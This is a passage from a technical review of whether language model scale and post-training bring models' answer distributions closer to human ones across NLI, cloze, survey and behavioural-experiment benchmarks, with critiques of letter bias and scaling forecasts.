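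Shuffling the letters is a more direct test. With three labels, a researcher can ask each question in all six possible orders and average the probabilities that each label receives. A pure letter preference then cancels out exactly, so the model in the table would score the same as a uniform guess at every stage. If the 8-billion-parameter model's training curve still fell after shuffling, a fading letter preference could not be the reason.

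*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters on 25 questions from a US census survey. With the answers in their usual order, the entropy of base models' answers rose with model size, whatever the question was about. That trend disappeared when the results were averaged over different answer orders, and base models of all sizes gave each answer nearly equal probability. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer had an especially strong preference for the option labeled A.

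Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared model sizes rather than training checkpoints, and a question about someone's health insurance gives a model far less to reason from than an NLI item does. Their result still shows that the letters labeling the answer choices can by themselves produce a smooth trend in answer distributions.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a correction that takes less compute than asking every question six times. It estimates a model's letter preference from 5% of the items and divides that preference out of the answers to the rest. This reduced the overall skew towards favoured letters, but answers still changed with the order of the options about as often as before. The correction would probably remove much of the false improvement from an average but leave the predictions for individual items unreliable.

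### When models learn to use answer letters

To answer by letter, a model has to choose an option and then find its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) found these two steps inside models. The position of the chosen option is detectable right after the model has processed the last option, but the letter is detectable only later.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues isolated the second step with questions that contain their own answer. In one, the model reads that corn is yellow and then has to pick corn's colour from four lettered options. The accuracy of Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from near chance to near 100% on these questions between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. A divergence measured through answer letters could therefore drop sharply at this point even if the model's judgement of the items had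 not changed.

At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, the model ranked the right letter first by a small margin, which widened with further training until the model put most of its probability on one letter. That is desirable when a question has one right answer, such as the colour of corn, but on an item where people split 50 to 40, the same growth would eventually make the model too confident. Wiegreffe and colleagues found smaller margins on datasets that the model handled less well, so contested NLI items may be less affected. Longer training could still bring a model closer to people at first, as its letter preference fades, and then take it further away. Comparing the entropy of the model and human distributions at each checkpoint would show whether this happens.

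The variance study by Madaan and colleagues shows how much the scoring format matters. It scored the same ten models in two ways on MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options each. When the models had to choose a letter, accuracy after 210 billion tokens was 26%, about chance, and τ was 0.09. When the study instead compared the probabilities of the answer texts, accuracy was 37% and τ was 0.95, so the models had been learning the material even though their letter choices didn't show it.

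In a later and longer training run, a 13-billion-parameter model's letter-based accuracy jumped at around 800 billion tokens and overtook its text-based score. The 8-billion-parameter NLI run might also have been in the phase before such a jump, but that phase would have had to last for 2 trillion tokens.

Scoring each option by its text instead of its letter would suit the abductive items, whose options are full sentences. It works less well for SNLI and MNLI. "Neutral" is a much more common word than "entailment", so this method would replace a bias toward certain letters with one toward common words.

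### Sentence completions

Researchers can avoid answer options by asking people to supply the next word of a sentence, which psychologists call a cloze task. If 100 people respond, the shares of their answers form a distribution that researchers can compare with a base model's next-token probabilities, which require no special prompt. The task tests a different skill from NLI, but it is much closer to the pretraining objective.

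Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, compared people's answers to 3,085 unfinished sentences with the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text, with public checkpoints. Each sentence had at least 100 human answers. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common were hive, swarm, bee, nest and wasp. The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match exactly, to measure how closely a model's ranking of these answers matched people's.

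The correlation rose with model size, but the gains shrank quickly beyond 410 million parameters, and no model's correlation reached 0.5. Across five checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter model, the correlation rose until about step 50,000 of 143,000, or about 105 billion of the 300 billion training tokens, and then levelled off.

Five checkpoints of one small model are weak evidence for a plateau. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, extended the test to checkpoints of models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They again found diminishing returns, and the fit declined at the longest training times, so the plateau was not limited to one model size. But Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, less than a sixth of the text in the two NLI runs, and a larger model could keep improving for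 longer.

In the newer study, too, larger models generally ranked human answers better. The models ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the best correlation, 0.49, came from a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Larger models also seem to depend less on short, familiar word sequences. Jacobs and Grobol scored each possible next word by how often it follows the preceding few words on Wikipedia. These scores correlated at 0.57 with the predictions of the 70-million-parameter model, 0.44 with those of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and only 0.18 with people's answers.

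Agreement on word meaning improved less. For each word, the researchers found the 20 words closest in meaning, once using the sentences where people gave that word and once using those where the model predicted it. The two sets overlapped by 48.7% for the 70-million-parameter model and 49.8% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

Rank correlation doesn't measure whether the probabilities themselves match, and here they did not. The 2.8-billion-parameter model assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that 75% of people gave. Some of the missing probability went to words that nobody gave. Even when Jacobs and Grobol rescaled the probabilities to cover only people's answers, the model still gave most of them too little, though it may have given slightly too much to near-unanimous ones. Fine-tuned NLI classifiers usually make the opposite error, putting too much probability on one label.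 A model's next-word probabilities could therefore keep moving closer to people's after the order of its answers has stopped improving, and the published correlations would not show it.

The distance between two groups of people, which serves as the reference for a model's distance, is also higher when answers are open-ended. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) used a corpus with about 40 human answers per context. They split the people into two groups and found an average total variation distance of 0.443 between them. The distance between GPT-2, a small base model from OpenAI, and the full set of human answers was 0.607. Each human group had only about 20 people per context, so sampling noise inflates the human figure and makes GPT-2 look closer to human agreement than it is.

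Groot and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further on the original passages, which have a single continuation for each context, and the distance barely changed, at 0.612. Training it instead on the many words that people had supplied reduced the distance to 0.550. These results suggest that more ordinary text may do little to bring the model closer to people's answers. However, the corpus has only 55 passages, a tiny amount of text compared with a pretraining run.

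### Reversals between checkpoints

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked disagreement among annotators across pretraining checkpoints, although open models such as Olmo and Pythia make this possible. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) comes fairly close. It compares models, including several stages of Olmo 3, with human ratings of emotions, but it starts at mid-training, a late phase with specially chosen data, so it misses most of pretraining. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) covers checkpoints from 10% to 100% of Olmo 3's pretraining, but its questions test factual recall and have a correct answer, so its results don't apply to items on which people disagree.

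Other work on checkpoints suggests that progress may not be steady. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) found that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia got worse on 8 of 12 tasks as it trained. In one of these, the model was supposed to end a famous quotation with a specified wrong word, but longer training made it more likely to give the familiar ending. The researchers had picked tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, so this result doesn't show how common such declines are.

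*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found much more abrupt changes in a current model. One of its prompts contains three solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it copies the pattern and 8 if it does the arithmetic. Olmo 3 32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The answer probabilities showed such swings too, so they were not just a side effect of scoring answers as right or wrong. Larger models were more stable, but showed the same swings on harder tasks.

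These prompts are deliberately misleading, and the same models were stable on ten common datasets, so NLI is more likely to resemble the stable cases. But Madaan and colleagues used one fixed set of solved examples. Their accuracy curves come from prompts with four examples, and since there are only three answer letters, at least one must appear twice. A checkpoint that briefly copied the letters in the prompt would move away from the human label distributions for reasons unrelated to the item. Redrawing the examples for each item would reduce this risk.

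Merging neighbouring checkpoints by averaging their parameters can smooth a training curve. In *MaP* (2025), merging raised τ from 0.579 to 0.845 on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, which suggests that much of the unsteadiness there was temporary noise in the parameters. Wen and colleagues found that merging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Merging could also help test whether a divergence curve has a steady underlying trend, since reversals that persisted after merging would count against one.

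Even a smooth curve doesn't isolate the effect of more text, because developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, towards the end of a run. *EvoLM* (2025) found that snapshots taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run did worse than models that had completed full runs of those lengths. Part of any late fall in divergence could therefore come from the lower learning rate. Separately trained models, like those in the suite that Ziems and colleagues used, avoid this problem if each one completes its own learning-rate schedule.

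## Whether the trend holds for survey answers and behavioural choices

Outside inference tasks, the best evidence that scale helps comes from Ziems and colleagues. They tested separately trained base models on an opinion survey, a set of psychology experiments and a long-running study of American adults. Models with more training compute predicted people better on all three. The gains varied widely between countries and between experiments, and part of the survey gain could arise because models trained with more compute are less biased toward certain answer letters.

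People who answer a survey question such as "How important is family in your life?" report something about themselves, so the share choosing each answer depends on who takes the survey. In NLI annotation, by contrast, everyone reads the same two sentences, and the split reflects how they interpret them. A model's survey answers are compared with those of a named population, such as women in rural Bangladesh, and another population may answer the same question very differently. To match the shares, the model needs some indication of which population is meant, and its training text has to contain some information about that population.

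### Fixed-compute sweeps

For their main test, Ziems and colleagues used 85 existing base models that Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) had trained for *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*. These models have 0.2 to 12 billion parameters and share one architecture and one training corpus, a filtered set of web pages called DCLM. Held, Hall and colleagues also trained 85 models on each of two other corpora, for 255 in all.

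Held and colleagues trained language models in fixed-compute sweeps. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so at a fixed budget a larger model trains on less text. For example, 10²⁰ operations are enough to train a model with 0.2 billion parameters on about 83 billion tokens, one with 1 billion parameters on 17 billion tokens, or one with 12 billion parameters on 1.4 billion tokens.

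Within each budget, the smallest models have too few parameters to make full use of the text, and the largest have seen too little of it. The best split lies somewhere in between. Repeating the sweep at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ gives one best split per budget, and Ziems and colleagues fitted a line through those points:

log(loss) ≈ α + β log(compute)

A negative β means loss falls as compute grows. If β is −0.25, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56.

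The sweeps avoid a problem with comparing finished models, which is that the larger model has often also seen more text or a different kind of text. Each sweep holds compute constant and varies how it is split between parameters and tokens. However, the fitted line doesn't isolate the effect of parameters, because tokens also increase along it. Results from the same 85 models could show whether extra parameters or extra text improves survey answers more at equal compute, but Ziems and colleagues report only the line through the best splits.

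Each line was probably fitted to seven points. Among the behavioural experiments, a fit that explained 59% of the variation in loss was statistically significant at the 5% level, but one that explained 54% was not. For a standard test of the slope, the significance cutoff falls between those two values only with seven points.

### Distributions and individual choices

The survey is the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, with data from 17 countries and territories. Ziems and colleagues divided respondents into groups by country, sex, age, education, social class, religiosity and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. They kept only questions that at least 30 members of a group had answered. The prompt describes a group through multiple-choice questions with the answers filled in, such as "Female", "Primary education" and "Rural", followed by the target question.

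Psych-101 is a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. Many are bandit tasks, in which a participant repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In one prompt, a participant has pressed T for 80 points, Y for 81 and P for 61, and the model has to predict which key the participant presses next.

*Americans' Changing Lives* is a longitudinal study that has interviewed the same panel of adults in six waves since 1986. The model receives a person's earlier answers and predicts their 2019 answer to one question.

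The r² in the table is the share of the variation in loss that the fitted line explains.

| Task | What the model predicts | Loss | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | How a demographic group's answers split | KL divergence between the group's distribution and the model's | 0.85 |
| Psych-101 | One participant's next choice | Negative log probability of that choice | 0.97 |
| *Americans' Changing Lives* | One person's answer in 2019 | Negative log probability of that answer | 0.88 |

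Only the World Values Survey loss compares whole distributions, and its fit is the weakest of the three. r² also doesn't measure how fast loss falls. It would be 1 even if loss barely fell, as long as the points lay exactly on the fitted line.

The two other losses are still informative about distributions. Average loss is the KL divergence plus the entropy of people's choices. That entropy doesn't depend on the model, so when loss falls on the same set of choices, the model's KL divergence from people falls by the same amount.

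The size of the remaining gap is unknown because people's true choice probabilities are unknown. Two participants in a bandit task rarely see the same sequence of payoffs, so there is usually only one human choice per situation. If people would split 70 to 30 between two keys, a model that predicted exactly those shares would still have a loss of 0.61. A poor model of much more predictable people could have the same loss.

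Ziems and colleagues forecast how well models will predict individual choices. On one bandit task, the best open model matched participants' choices 72% of the time, with a loss of 0.7. They estimate that 40 times more compute would lower the loss to 0.2 and raise accuracy to 90%. With two options, however, no amount of compute can lower the loss to 0.2 unless people's choices are at least about as predictable as a 95 to 5 split.

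The forecast for the longitudinal study is more pessimistic. The best open model, Yi 1.5 34B, reached 65% accuracy, and Ziems and colleagues estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times more compute. Extending their trend line to a loss of zero gives a maximum accuracy of 77%. Even that is optimistic, since a loss of zero would require each person's answer to be fully predictable from their earlier ones.

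### Countries that appear rarely in the training text

The 85 models are small by current standards, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 open base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Because these models differ in training data and design as well as size, the researchers combined each model's scores on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming into a single measure of general ability. They then checked how well this measure predicted each model's divergence from survey answers.

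The relationship was strong for some countries and almost absent for others. General ability explained 60% of the variation between models for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The lowest divergence among the 35 models ranged from 0.23 for India to 0.48 for Myanmar.

Ziems and colleagues attribute the uneven results to how often a country appears in the training text. They counted mentions of each country's largest cities in a one-billion-token sample of DCLM, and found 27,107 for Canada and 761 for Burma. General ability predicted the models' divergence better for countries whose cities appeared more often, with a rank correlation of 0.8 and an ordinary correlation of 0.7.

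The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The published counts cover eight of the 17 countries and territories. With eight points, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so 0.7 is borderline. Pakistan also fits the pattern poorly, because its cities had almost five times as many mentions as Myanmar's, yet general ability predicted its results slightly worse. In addition, the correlation concerns the 35 open models, most of which were trained on text other than DCLM, the training corpus of the 85 models.

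Scale can help even where the link to general ability is weak. In the controlled suite, divergence for Myanmar fell as compute increased, with a linear fit (r² = 0.9) slightly better than the one for the survey as a whole. Results for the open models could be more scattered because their developers used compute for different things. Training on more mathematics and code would raise a model's benchmark scores without teaching it anything about Burmese opinion.

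To show that under-represented populations improve more slowly, researchers need to compare the slopes of the compute lines, and Held and colleagues did this for varieties of English. They model the error on each kind of text as a power law in compute F. The ratio between the error on one variety and the error on US English is then also a power law:

G(F) = γF^(Δβ)

The constant γ represents the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. The gap narrows if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive.

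Held and colleagues measured how well all 255 models predicted written English from ten regions. Predictions improved in absolute terms for every variety. Relative to US English, Canadian English caught up by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, depending on the corpus, and Singaporean English barely moved. Nigerian English fell behind by 0.3 to 0.8 points and Sri Lankan English by 0.5 to 0.9. These rates of change correlated at 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English speakers online in each region when researchers collected the texts.

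Measuring models at only one amount of compute can hide differences in how fast they improve. On one of the three corpora, Nigerian and Singaporean English were within a point of each other at 10¹⁸ operations. By 10²⁰, Singaporean English was about 2% behind US English and Nigerian English about 5%. This is better evidence of unequal improvement than the correlations with general ability, because it compares rates directly and holds for three corpora. But predicting how Nigerians write is a different task from predicting how they would answer a survey.

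### The forecast for Myanmar

Ziems and colleagues estimate that divergence for Myanmar "will approach zero with as little as 83 times the compute". They start from the best open model's divergence of 0.48 and assume it falls by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in compute, the slope from the controlled suite, which gives 10^(0.48/0.25) = 83.

That calculation treats the slope as the amount of divergence lost with each tenfold increase in compute. In the power law that the paper states, β is a slope between logarithms, so the divergence shrinks by a constant proportion and never reaches zero:

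0.48 × 83^(−0.25) ≈ 0.16

That would still be a large improvement, to a third of the original divergence.

The correct reading of the slope depends on whether the vertical axis of the Myanmar plot shows divergence or its logarithm. The paper describes its fits as "log-linear", which could mean either. If the axis shows divergence itself, the arithmetic is right, but at 100 times the compute the line would give a divergence of −0.02, which is impossible. The line must flatten before that, and the data don't show where. The forecast of zero is therefore unreliable on both readings.

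Even the figure of 0.16 is uncertain. With seven points and an r² of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.15 to −0.35. If the power law holds at all, the divergence after an 83-fold increase could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.10.

The trend would have to hold far outside the range in which Ziems and colleagues measured it. The slope comes from models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, while the starting value of 0.48 comes from one of the 35 open models, which are generally much larger. Training Yi 1.5 34B, for example, took about 7 × 10²³ operations, over 7,000 times that limit. Ziems and colleagues cite a case in which similar laws predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, at 300 times the compute of the largest run used to fit them. That is encouraging for loss in general but doesn't establish that results on opinion surveys follow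 the same pattern. Ziems and colleagues also advise treating their forecasts as rough magnitudes.

The KL divergence also can't be expected to reach zero, because the survey samples are small. If a model predicted a population's true answer shares exactly, its expected KL divergence from a sample of n people would be about (C − 1)/(2n), where C is the number of answer options. That is 0.05 for a group of 30 and a question with four options, and less for larger groups. Under the power law, getting from 0.48 to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times the compute, not 83 times.

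### Experiments on which scale did not help

Ziems and colleagues conclude that we should not expect scale alone to improve results on at least a third of the behavioural experiments. They base this on three relationships, which often give different results. The table shows the r² of each for eight experiments.

| Experiment | Loss and compute, 85 models | Loss and general ability, open models | Loss and accuracy, open models |
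|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring or repeating rewarded choices | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Learning categories, with amnesia patients | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Searching a very large set of options | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Switching between related tasks | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Learning tasks without forgetting earlier ones | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Choosing between risky gambles | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Exploration and patience for rewards | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
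| Options whose rewards are correlated | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Of the eight experiments counted in the "at least a third", only the one with correlated rewards had a compute slope of zero. Ziems and colleagues included the other seven because lower loss did not reliably raise accuracy, which is how often the model's most probable choice matched the participant's.

Accuracy is the wrong test of whether a model matches human distributions, because the model's probabilities can move closer to people's without changing which key it rates most likely. In the experiment on learning without forgetting, loss followed compute closely but accuracy had almost no relation to loss, so the models may have moved closer to people's choice probabilities. Ziems and colleagues are right that a researcher who needs to predict individual choices would still gain little.

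The evidence that scale doesn't help is stronger for six experiments in which the slope of loss on compute was not statistically significant. They include the risky gambles, the correlated rewards and a bandit task with schizophrenia patients. Each line was fitted to only seven points, so some of these experiments could still have modest real slopes.

Ziems and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion on transcripts of the experiments. Fine-tuning might reveal an effect of size that prompting alone can't show in small models. The researchers used the five experiments at the bottom of the table and two where scale had clearly helped.

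In both comparison experiments, the largest model did significantly better than the smallest. Of the five weak experiments, only the one on exploration and patience showed a significant gain. Its participants were psychology students at one university, and Ziems and colleagues suggest that pretraining left the models with a poor representation of that group, which fine-tuning corrected. The other four showed no significant gain in either model family.

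Ziems and colleagues interpret three of the four flat results as a gap between human and model heuristics that scale can't close. For example, people may have their own ways of working out which rewards go together, or risk preferences that shift from one session to the next. They treat the fourth result, on switching between related tasks, as noise because performance did not rise steadily with model size. But the loss could also be flat because even the smallest fine-tuned model had already learned people's choice probabilities. The remaining loss would then be the entropy of their choices, which a larger model couldn't reduce. Risk preferences that shift between sessions would raise that entropy. Testing some participants twice in identical situations would help show how predictable they are and whether any gap remains.

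The test set is also small, with 520 transcripts, or an average of fewer than 25 for each experiment in the analysis. The gains on the comparison experiments show that the test can detect a large effect, but the null results don't rule out a smaller one.

Models may still improve on the correlated-rewards experiment, even though its slope was zero. Among the open models, the more capable ones had lower loss on it, and general ability explained 36% of the variation. Improvement may begin only above 10²⁰ operations, or it may depend on training data that the 85 models lacked. Ziems and colleagues' finding of no effect therefore applies to models trained on web text with little compute, and to fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters.

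### Answer order

A survey trend can also come from the format of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave base models questions from a US census survey and found that the entropy of the answers rose with model size, but this trend disappeared when they averaged over different answer orders. They also compared the models' answers with the census, which tests whether larger models are closer to people.

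They compared each model's averaged answers with those of about 3.2 million Americans. People split almost evenly on some questions, such as their sex, while on others nearly everyone gives the same answer, such as no to having given birth in the past year. Base models of every size gave close to equal probability to every option on both kinds of question, so they matched the human answers no better than a uniform guess would.

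Instruction-tuned models varied more between questions but did not consistently come closer to the census, except in a group of models with more than 70 billion parameters, where instruction tuning clearly reduced the divergence. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model can be closer to uniform than to people and still match people better than a uniform guess does. Suppose 90% of people answer yes and a model gives yes a probability of 0.65. In the direction that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use, KL(model‖census), the model is 0.23 from people and 0.05 from uniform, but a uniform guess is 0.51 from people. GPT-4 could therefore have matched people better than a uniform guess on many of the other 19 questions.

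The result for base models is harder to dismiss, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The standard prompt contained only a question and its answer options, so nothing in it indicated that the respondent was from the United States in 2019. Ziems and colleagues describe the respondent with seven characteristics before asking the question, which gives the model far more information about the respondent. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results with prompt wordings from several earlier survey studies.

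Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer another explanation for why models match some populations better than others. A model with nearly uniform answers will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, even if its answers contain no information about any group. With four options, such a model has a KL divergence of 0.11 from a group that splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, but 0.83 from one that splits 85, 10, 3 and 2 percent. They found this pattern in the census data and in opinion surveys covering 60 American demographic groups and 60 national populations. It can explain why earlier work found base models closest to lower-income and politically moderate Americans, whose answers were among the most evenly spread.

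The same cause could explain part of the difference between India (0.23) and Myanmar (0.48), if people in Myanmar gave more lopsided answers. Ziems and colleagues don't report what a uniform guess would score for each country, so it isn't clear how much of the gap reflects what the models have learned.

The same doubt applies to the effect of compute on the World Values Survey. Ziems and colleagues do not report shuffling the answer options, and their models are likely to have strong letter preferences because they were trained with little compute. The 13-billion-parameter model whose letter-based exam accuracy jumped at around 800 billion tokens had by then used about 600 times the compute of the largest budget in the study. A preference for one letter that faded between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations would make divergence fall smoothly even if the models learned nothing about the populations.

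The scoring method gives some protection, because Ziems and colleagues score the whole answer, such as "A. Very important", instead of the letter alone. Held and colleagues had found this format more predictable on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Scale explained 61% of the variation in loss with whole answers and 28% with letters alone, while the best accuracy was almost the same with both formats.

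But the letter still comes first, so the probability of the whole answer is the probability of "A" multiplied by the probability of the text that follows it. A competent model can copy that text from the prompt once it has produced the letter, so the second factor is close to 1 for every option and the score depends almost entirely on the letter. A weak model copies badly, and each extra token is another chance for an error, so longer answers get lower scores. Without an adjustment for length, better copying would also make the distribution look more human for reasons unrelated to opinion.

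The other two tasks are less exposed to this problem. In the Psych-101 example, the keys are T, Y, P and Z, and a model can learn from the participant's history which ones were rewarded. The longitudinal study uses written answers without letters, so a preference for the letter A can't explain falling loss there. But a model can do well by repeating the person's previous answer, so falling loss may partly reflect better use of the prompt. The trend therefore most needs checking on the survey, which is the only one of the three tasks that compares whole distributions.

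The check would take little work because Held and colleagues have released all the models, and Ziems and colleagues have released their data and code. Running the 85 models again with the options in several orders, and averaging the answers as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would show how much of the slope remains. A second test could shuffle each person's characteristics between groups. If a model's divergence fell just as fast when the prompt described the wrong population, the improvement would have little to do with predicting how answers differ between populations.

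## How post-training changes the effect of model size

Most models that people use have been post-trained, which can change a label distribution as much as adding parameters does. Comparing a small chat model with a large one therefore mixes the effect of size with the effect of post-training on each model. Madaan and colleagues avoided this by testing base models, and Ziems and colleagues mostly did the same. In SimBench, the largest benchmark to cover both base and post-trained models, the post-trained ones improve much faster with size. But post-training improves the match to human answers on questions where people agree and worsens it on the questions that divide them most.

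### How rewards narrow a distribution

Ni and colleagues distinguish two main kinds of post-training by where the reward comes from. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that score well with a second model trained on people's choices between answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests.

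Training of this kind often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, q₀. If answer y earns reward r(y) and the penalty has weight β, the best possible distribution is

q(y) ∝ q₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting model also gives A a probability of 0.60. In the standard model of preferences, A's reward exceeds B's by the log odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by about 58, which raises its probability to 0.99. If answers could instead be checked, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training would multiply the odds of the right answer by about 22,000.

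Hu and colleagues instead attribute the narrowing to a change in which KL divergence is minimised. Pretraining minimises KL(p‖q), which penalises a model for missing anything people say. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(q‖σ), where σ is the distribution the rewards favour, and this lets a model leave out some of the answers in σ. The difference matters for long texts, where a model can't match σ exactly, but not for three labels, where it can and both divergences are then zero. For labels, σ itself better explains the narrowing, because it is already much sharper than people's preferences.

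Post-training seldom includes NLI items or survey questions, so the formula can't show how far the narrowing spreads to them. Kang and colleagues found that the narrowing does spread to ordinary conversation. For the instruction-tuned models, but not their base models, the model's own replies were far more predictable than human ones. The results are for dialogue, not labels, and only the tuned models were told to simulate a user.

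### SimBench scores by model size

The SimBench score compares a model's total variation distance from people with that of a uniform guess:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(people, model) / average TV(people, uniform))

The average in the denominator covers all the questions in a dataset. A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess averages 0, and a negative score means a worse match than the uniform guess. Hu and colleagues averaged the score over two sets of questions, 7,167 about broad populations and 6,343 about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49.

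The 45 models range from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Thirteen of them appear in both base and final instruction-tuned versions.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3, 7, 14, 32, 72 | 8.8, 8.8, 11.9, 12.3, 13.3 | −12.0, 6.4, 20.8, 23.8, 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 4.1, 1.2 | −0.2, 16.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | −0.7, 7.7, 5.5 | −1.9, 18.6, 18.3 |
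| OLMo 2 | 7, 13, 32 | 2.6, 13.8, 15.9 | −21.4, 9.6, 18.3 |

Tuning lowered the score of all five models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and raised it for seven of the eight larger ones. The improvement from a small tuned model to a large one is therefore the improvement between their base models plus the difference in how tuning changed their scores. The next table shows both parts for the smallest and largest models in each family.

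| Family | Improvement, tuned models | Improvement, base models | Difference in what tuning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 to 72 billion | 39.7 | 4.5 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 16.7 | −2.9 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3, 4 to 27 billion | 20.2 | 6.2 | 14.1 |
| OLMo 2, 7 to 32 billion | 39.7 | 13.3 | 26.3 |

In every family, most of the tuned models' improvement comes from the last column. Someone who looked only at the chat models would greatly overestimate how much size helped the base models.

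The last column also reflects a change of method, since only the tuned models wrote percentages. A small model may write poor percentages even if it has learned something about how people would answer. Part of the steep improvement among tuned models could therefore come from larger models following the format better.

Using letter probabilities for both kinds of model would also have skewed the comparison, because they often put post-trained models' scores far below zero. Ni and colleagues found that, for post-trained models, written percentages were closer to the human label distribution than repeated samples in 98% of comparisons on contested items, but repeated samples usually predicted the majority label better.

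Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of points. The tuned Llama models fit this description. Their scores rose at a rate of 18 points per tenfold increase between 8 and 70 billion parameters and 16 between 70 and 405 billion, reaching 28.4 at the largest size. The tuned Qwen models fit it less well, gaining 14 points when parameters doubled from 7 to 14 billion and only 7 more over the next fivefold increase.

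The fall among the base Llama models may be an artefact of how the models were stored. To save memory, Hu and colleagues used 4 bits per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter base models and 8 for smaller base models. In a check on the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, using 4 bits instead of 16 raised the total variation distance from 0.262 to 0.272. This is equivalent to about 3 points, the size of the fall. The same check on a Qwen model showed almost no change, so the explanation is possible but uncertain.

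The scores provide little evidence about ChaosNLI in particular, because only 500 of the roughly 13,500 questions come from it and Hu and colleagues break the results down by dataset only for the five best models. A trend across all 20 datasets could hold even if agreement on inference items didn't improve with size. The data are public, so anyone with the models' answers could check this.

Even the best models did worse than a uniform guess on some datasets, including ones about Machiavellian attitudes, belief in conspiracy theories and how funny a joke is. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training discourages models from reproducing unusual or disapproved views, a problem that extra parameters may not fix. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 40.8. Anthropic released it in February 2025, so these scores describe models well behind the current ones.

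### One set of sizes, several kinds of post-training

The clearest evidence of how post-training changes the effect of model size comes from OLMo 2, because Hu and colleagues scored it at several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model on example answers. Preference training then uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the final stage rewards the model for correct answers to questions whose answers can be checked.

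| Stage | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| Preference training | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| Final model | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

Models at all three tuned stages gave their answers as written percentages, so the method can't explain the differences between stages. The 13-billion-parameter model was 9 points worse than the 7-billion one after supervised fine-tuning, but 29 points better after preference training. Preference training also raised the scores of the two larger models and lowered the score of the smallest, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

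Reinforcement learning with rewards for checkable answers changed no score here by more than 2 points. This is evidence against the idea that each further stage of reinforcement learning makes models match human label distributions less well.

After further training on Psych-101, the collection of psychology experiments, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models was closer to people than the larger one. Minitaur (8 billion parameters) scored 14.5 and Centaur (70 billion) scored 8.5. Among the ordinary instruction-tuned versions, the larger model led by 17 points.

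Training on human choices and training on instructions also helped on different questions. At both sizes, the instruction-tuned Llamas did best on questions where people agreed. Centaur and Minitaur, which were trained on human choices, were weaker on those questions and did better the more people disagreed.

### Where tuning helps and where it hurts

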